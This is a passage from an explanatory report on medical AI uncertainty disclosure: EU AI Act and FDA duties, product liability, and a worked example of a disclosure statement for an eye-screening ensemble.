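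LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to separate in practice, but reply that the separation need not be perfect, provided someone can audit each decision. Their proposal is best defended by going further and treating the AI's label as a claim to be checked. After an injury, an independent examiner would investigate what kind of uncertainty there really was. The developer would be responsible unless it could show that the model had not been at fault, so it would gain nothing by labelling its own errors as aleatoric.

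In the potassium example, the examiner could look up 25 similar patients who stayed on the drug. If their levels averaged 0.6 above the predictions, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap, because the average of 25 patients would typically vary by only 0.04. To learn whether a case was a close call, the examiner could give the same facts to several physicians who had not seen the AI's answer and check whether they disagreed. To test whether a patient was rare in the training data, the examiner could count similar records without using the AI's epistemic estimate.

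This version of the proposal is defensible, but it needs records that the developer might prefer not to keep or share. A rare patient also may not have 25 counterparts. Utah's contract requires Doctronic to log every decision point and make the logs available for review, which would give an examiner some records to start with.

The state's rules assign responsibility without regard to the type of uncertainty. Every prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name, and patients keep their right to sue. The licensing division has agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber if that physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider, but this agreement doesn't protect the physician from a lawsuit. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients,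 according to TechTarget.

A physician also needs enough time after an escalation to have a fair chance of catching an error. LaRocco and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would still accept responsibility if they had to review an unfamiliar patient's case in a hurry.

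## Legal duties to disclose limits in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act will require developers to tell hospitals how accurate their systems are and what could make them less accurate. In the United States, the FDA recommends similar disclosures for medical devices. Neither explicitly requires a system to show how uncertain its output is for a particular patient, which is what a physician responsible for an escalated case most needs to know.

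### What developers must tell hospitals under the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes most software that diagnoses patients or guides their treatment. Article 13 requires the developer, whom the Act calls the provider, to supply instructions with every such system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must include:

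- the system's accuracy, the metrics behind that figure, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people and details of the training and test data
- "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the output
- measures for human oversight, including technical ones that make the output easier to interpret.

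According to the Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, the purpose is to enable deployers to understand how a system works and what its strengths and limitations are. A developer who knows that an eye-screening system is less accurate with a different camera would have to disclose that. Even a developer who had never tested a different camera could hardly call the problem unforeseeable, since researchers have documented it.

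Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life. Developers must declare that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions, but the Act does not prescribe the metrics. In Band and colleagues' eye-screening study, AUC was higher on the Indian photographs, although referring uncertain cases worked much less well there. A developer could truthfully declare such an AUC and omit whether the uncertainty scores find errors. If a hospital uses those scores to decide which patients a specialist sees, the scores are part of the system's output. The better reading is that the developer must then also declare how well the scores work.

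Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly and override it. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is weak protection, since even doctors with AI training did worse when the advice was flawed. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility as divided asymmetrically between developers and deployers. The developer must enable awareness, but the hospital deploying the system decides how much time a doctor has to check each answer.

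Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 mentions uncertainty or confidence. A developer could argue that a clear manual is enough to help doctors interpret the output. A hospital could reply that no doctor can correctly interpret a 30% risk of cancer without knowing that an equally reasonable model might have given 12% or 45%.

### What hospitals owe in turn

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out duties that deployers also have. A hospital that deploys a system must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think following the instructions could endanger patients, it must stop using the system and promptly inform the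 developer and the authorities.

The hospital must also monitor the system, but on the basis of the developer's instructions, so poor disclosure by the developer weakens the hospital's monitoring too. If the instructions don't include following up a sample of the patients whom the system cleared, the hospital could comply with them and never discover the model's confident errors.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July and weakened a related duty. Article 4 had required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but it now requires them only to take measures that support it. Jiménez and colleagues set a much higher standard, accepting high-stakes use only if end users fully understand an estimate's limitations.

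Patients have the weakest rights. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to inform people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them, which must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Neither provision mentions the system's uncertainty, and both rights apply only to the uses listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is instead high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, so a patient has neither right under the Act when an AI system finds no disease in their eye photograph.

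### When the duties apply

The July amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the two new starting dates.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
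| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Earlier systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The European Union says the delay occurred because the technical standards and the national bodies that have to assess systems were not ready on time. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the amendments removed machinery from the high-risk rules but left medical devices in.

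Under the exception for earlier systems, a private clinic could buy an eye-screening system that came onto the market in July 2028 and use it for years without instructions that meet Article 13. The system could lose the exception if its networks were retrained on new photographs, depending on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

The Commission can now limit particular requirements for products, including medical devices, where other EU law protects people equally well. EU medical device law already requires instructions to describe a device's performance and remaining risks, so hospitals should get some disclosure before 2028. The Commission must also publish guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which could clarify whether helping a doctor interpret an output includes showing how uncertain it is.

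### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance on what developers should submit when they ask to market a device that uses AI. The agency labels the draft "Not for implementation" and describes its recommendations as non-binding. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

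According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, the draft recommends that labels disclose the use of AI and describe the model's role, inputs, outputs and limitations. It suggests a model card (a short summary of the model in a standard format) and advises developers to design an interface that builds trust without encouraging over-reliance. The law firm King & Spalding adds that the interface should provide important information throughout the device's use. The draft counts the screen, packaging, labelling and training as parts of the interface.

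If a score determines whether a specialist sees a patient, it is surely important information. The draft therefore gives a developer good reason to display the score with each result, but does not require it.

In January 2026, the FDA revised a separate guidance on clinical decision support software, which advises clinicians about individual patients. The guidance interprets a law that exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The guidance recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and known gaps, such as missing or unexpected data.

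This recommendation comes closest to disclosure at each decision, but it concerns gaps in the patient's record, not in the model's training data. A complete record can still describe a kind of patient who was rare in that data. Eye-screening systems also do not qualify for the exemption, because they analyse images.

Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is also a priority for fiscal 2027.

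### Average accuracy and the patient at hand

A correctly declared accuracy can still mislead a doctor about one patient because it is an average, like the coverage of a conformal prediction set. Suppose a system makes errors on 50 of 1,000 test patients, and 23 of those errors are among the 100 patients who are unusual. A doctor who reads only the declared accuracy of 95% will expect a 5% chance of error for an unusual patient, when the real chance is 23%.

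Article 13's provision on specific groups would help if the unusual patients all had something recognisable in common, such as long-term dialysis. It would help less if each had an unusual combination of ordinary values, like the red wines that Wizgall and colleagues matched to white ones, because the developer could not list every such combination in a manual.

A general warning doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the doctors have time to recheck 100 of the 1,000 answers. If the manual warns only that the system may be less accurate for unusual patients, they might choose little better than at random and catch about five errors. If 20 of the errors are among the 100 answers with the highest uncertainty scores, the doctors could catch those 20 by rechecking those answers.

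The other 30 errors would have low scores, and some doctors would take a low score as reassurance. Disclosing a score with each decision therefore makes it more important to disclose average error rates too. A developer should report how often the system is wrong and how often it is wrong without a warning.

### Liability when a warning is missing

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, injured patients there will generally have to rely on the older rules, because a directive doesn't by itself create obligations between private parties.

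The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injuries that a defect causes, even if it was not negligent. Courts must consider a product's labelling and instructions when deciding whether it is defective. A sepsis alert could therefore be defective because its developer failed to disclose that patients on dialysis rarely receive a score.

The directive also makes such cases easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Once Article 13 applies, a patient could argue that instructions omitting a known limitation break such a rule.

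A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer whose ensemble missed an error shared by all its networks would struggle to use this defence, because published research describes this failure. A warning is not a complete defence either, since under the directive's preamble a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by warning about it.

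Claims against a hospital are mostly a matter of national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on negligence involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

In the United States, such claims fall mainly under state law. Most states follow the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the manufacturer of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn by informing the physician, who weighs the risks for each patient. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, applies this rule when health professionals are in a position to reduce the risk. If the manufacturer has reason to know that they are not, it should warn the patient directly.

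The doctrine assumes that a physician can use general information to judge one patient's case. This assumption is reasonable when a drug label warns about kidney disease, because the physician can test the patient's kidneys, but less so when a model doesn't indicate which of its answers rest on little evidence. In the later phases of Utah's pilot, the AI would send renewals to the pharmacy before any physician saw them, so no intermediary could act on a warning in time.

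Patients also usually have to show that a proper warning would have changed what the physician did. This is hard if the missing warning is a general statement that a model may be less accurate for unusual patients, because the physician might have read it months earlier and forgotten it. It is easier if the missing warning is an alert that would have appeared on screen just before the decision.

Other obstacles are specific to software and medical devices. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey's liability law. Federal law blocks most state claims over devices that went through the FDA's full premarket approval. It blocks fewer claims over devices the agency cleared because they were similar to an existing one. Most AI devices are cleared this way.

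### What an adequate statement would contain

Hospitals can ask for better disclosure in their contracts before any law requires it. Suppose an eye-screening system averages the answers of five networks and refers a patient to a specialist when their disagreement reaches 0.10 bits. Its developer could supply the following statement (all figures are invented for this example).

| Item | Statement |
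|---|---|
| Meaning | The score is the disagreement between five networks, measured as mutual information in bits. It is not the probability that an answer is wrong. |
| Included | Differences that come from the networks' random starting points. |
| Missed | Errors that all five networks share, and differences that another training sample would have produced. The score may not rise for a new camera or patient group. |
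| Test at hospital A | The system referred 200 of 1,000 patients. Of the other 800 answers, 16 were wrong (2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 3%). Random referral would have left about 40 errors. |
| Test at hospital B | The system referred 120 of 1,000 patients. Of the other 880 answers, 44 were wrong (5%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 7%). Random referral would have left about 53 errors. |
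| Untested groups | The tests included only 12 patients under 18 and 20 with previous laser treatment, too few to judge the score for either group. |
| Use | Use the score to choose extra patients for specialist review. Do not use a low score to cancel a review that a patient would otherwise receive. |
| Expiry | The statement expires after 12 months. It expires earlier if the clinic changes its camera, image software or model version, or if the system refers fewer than 15% or more than 25% of 500 consecutive patients. |

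The separate test results are more informative than their average. The pooled error rate is 3.6% (60 errors among 1,680 unreferred patients), which matches neither hospital's rate. The score also helped much more at hospital A than at hospital B. It removed 24 more errors than random referral would have at hospital A, and about nine more at hospital B.

The limits on the referral rate would invalidate the statement at hospital B almost immediately, since the system refers only 12% of patients there. This is correct, because hospital B needs its own threshold and a new test. At hospital A, if the true referral rate stayed at 20%, only about 1 in 200 batches of 500 patients would fall outside the limits by chance. The 12-month limit is still necessary because errors can increase without a change in the referral rate.

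The hospital needs the full statement to decide whether to buy the system and where to set the threshold, but few doctors would read it while treating a patient. For each unreferred patient, the doctor at hospital A might read in a shorter note that the networks agree, that they can still share an error, and that 2 in 100 such answers were wrong in the last local test. The note should not present the 2 in 100 as the patient's own risk, because it is an average over all unreferred patients.

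### How uncertainty enters an approval decision

Regulators and hospital boards need different evidence than doctors do. Xia and colleagues point out that evidence for approving or restricting a system depends more on scope, traceability and coverage than on calibration alone. Suppose one developer reports a calibration error of 0.01 without identifying the patients or the model version, while another reports 0.04 at three named hospitals and supplies the test records. The second developer's error is higher, but the report is more useful because a board can check whether the result applies to its own patients.

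Someone can also reuse the same figure in another document to support a different claim. In the example, 2% of the unreferred answers at hospital A were wrong. A salesperson might cite that result as evidence that the system is safe at hospital C, where nobody has tested it.

If the system records only whether it referred a patient, an auditor cannot establish after an injury whether the five networks agreed. Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the logs, but the auditor can use them to check for agreement only if the developer designed the system to record each network's answer. The record should also include the model version and the threshold in use that day.

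Even complete documents don't prove that the people who approve a system understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but Barrett and colleagues argue that this may no longer be true, because developers are under pressure to move quickly and AI can generate coherent documents that nobody has thought through.

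One proposal is for each decision-maker to write a personal statement claiming that they understand enough to make the decision. They would support the claim by showing that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

An assessor could ask a hospital's medical director what uncertainty score the eye-screening system gives when all five networks make the same mistake with the same confidence. The correct answer is zero. A director who expects a high score has not understood the estimate's main limitation, even after signing for the disclosure statement.

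Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to identify simplifications and judge whether each is true enough for its purpose. For example, the claim that disagreement between networks measures what a model doesn't know may be true enough for choosing which patients to review first, but not for deciding which patients need no review.

The proposal is at an early stage. Barrett and colleagues worked through two scenarios and devised tests of understanding, but have not tried them on real decision-makers. They also report that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models do not currently give customers a safety case for the model itself. A hospital that builds a tool on such a model may therefore be unable to give its board a complete safety case.

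### Transparency or a transfer of blame

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) makes the general case for disclosing uncertainty. It argues that well-calibrated and well-communicated uncertainty estimates can show whether a model has enough information to answer, which an explanation of the answer may not reveal. Most transparency research has focused on such explanations. In the paper's main example, a breast cancer model, the estimates could help doctors make diagnoses, patients understand their results, and review boards compare decisions across hospitals.

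They also expect uncertainty to expose unfairness. If young women are rare in the training data, the model may make more errors for them. Epistemic uncertainty should then be higher for them, but an ensemble's estimate may not show this because its networks can share the same error. A review board should therefore also compare error rates by age.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that poor communication can do harm. If many healthy patients' 95% intervals include early-stage cancer, doctors may start to override the model every time. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the predictions, might have been better for this task. For a bell-shaped distribution, that range is only about a third as wide as the 95% interval, but the evidence behind the prediction is the same, and a calibrated interquartile range would miss the true value half the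 time. A developer who made this change to win doctors' trust would have to explain it prominently.

The main objection to disclosure is that it can protect the developer more than the patient. A developer who adds "predictions may be unreliable for some patients" to a manual can later argue that the doctor knew the risk. The doctor may have had no way to identify those patients and no time to recheck everyone. LaRocco and colleagues' survey suggests that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI discloses its uncertainty and they approve its decision, so a warning could shift blame to them even if it doesn't improve the decision.

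The objection is strong against warnings the recipient can't act on, but it doesn't justify keeping limitations secret. Without disclosure, the doctor would still face the same errors and the hospital would have less reason to test for them. A better rule would let a warning reduce the developer's responsibility only if the recipient had the information, time and authority to act on it. The *Restatement* applies a similar idea to health professionals, based on whether they are in a position to reduce the risk.

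Under this rule, who should be told depends on the limitation. A doctor can't correct an error that five networks share, but the developer can look for one by comparing predictions with outcomes in each patient group. A hospital that is warned about a new camera can test the system before using it. A doctor who sees a high uncertainty score for one patient can examine the patient again or order another scan.

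EU medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks first through safe design, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training. A developer who finds that an ensemble makes wrong predictions with low uncertainty for dialysis patients should try to correct the model. If that fails, the system should send every dialysis patient to a doctor, whatever the uncertainty score. A warning in the manual would be adequate only if neither step were possible and the hospital could still use the warning to protect those patients.
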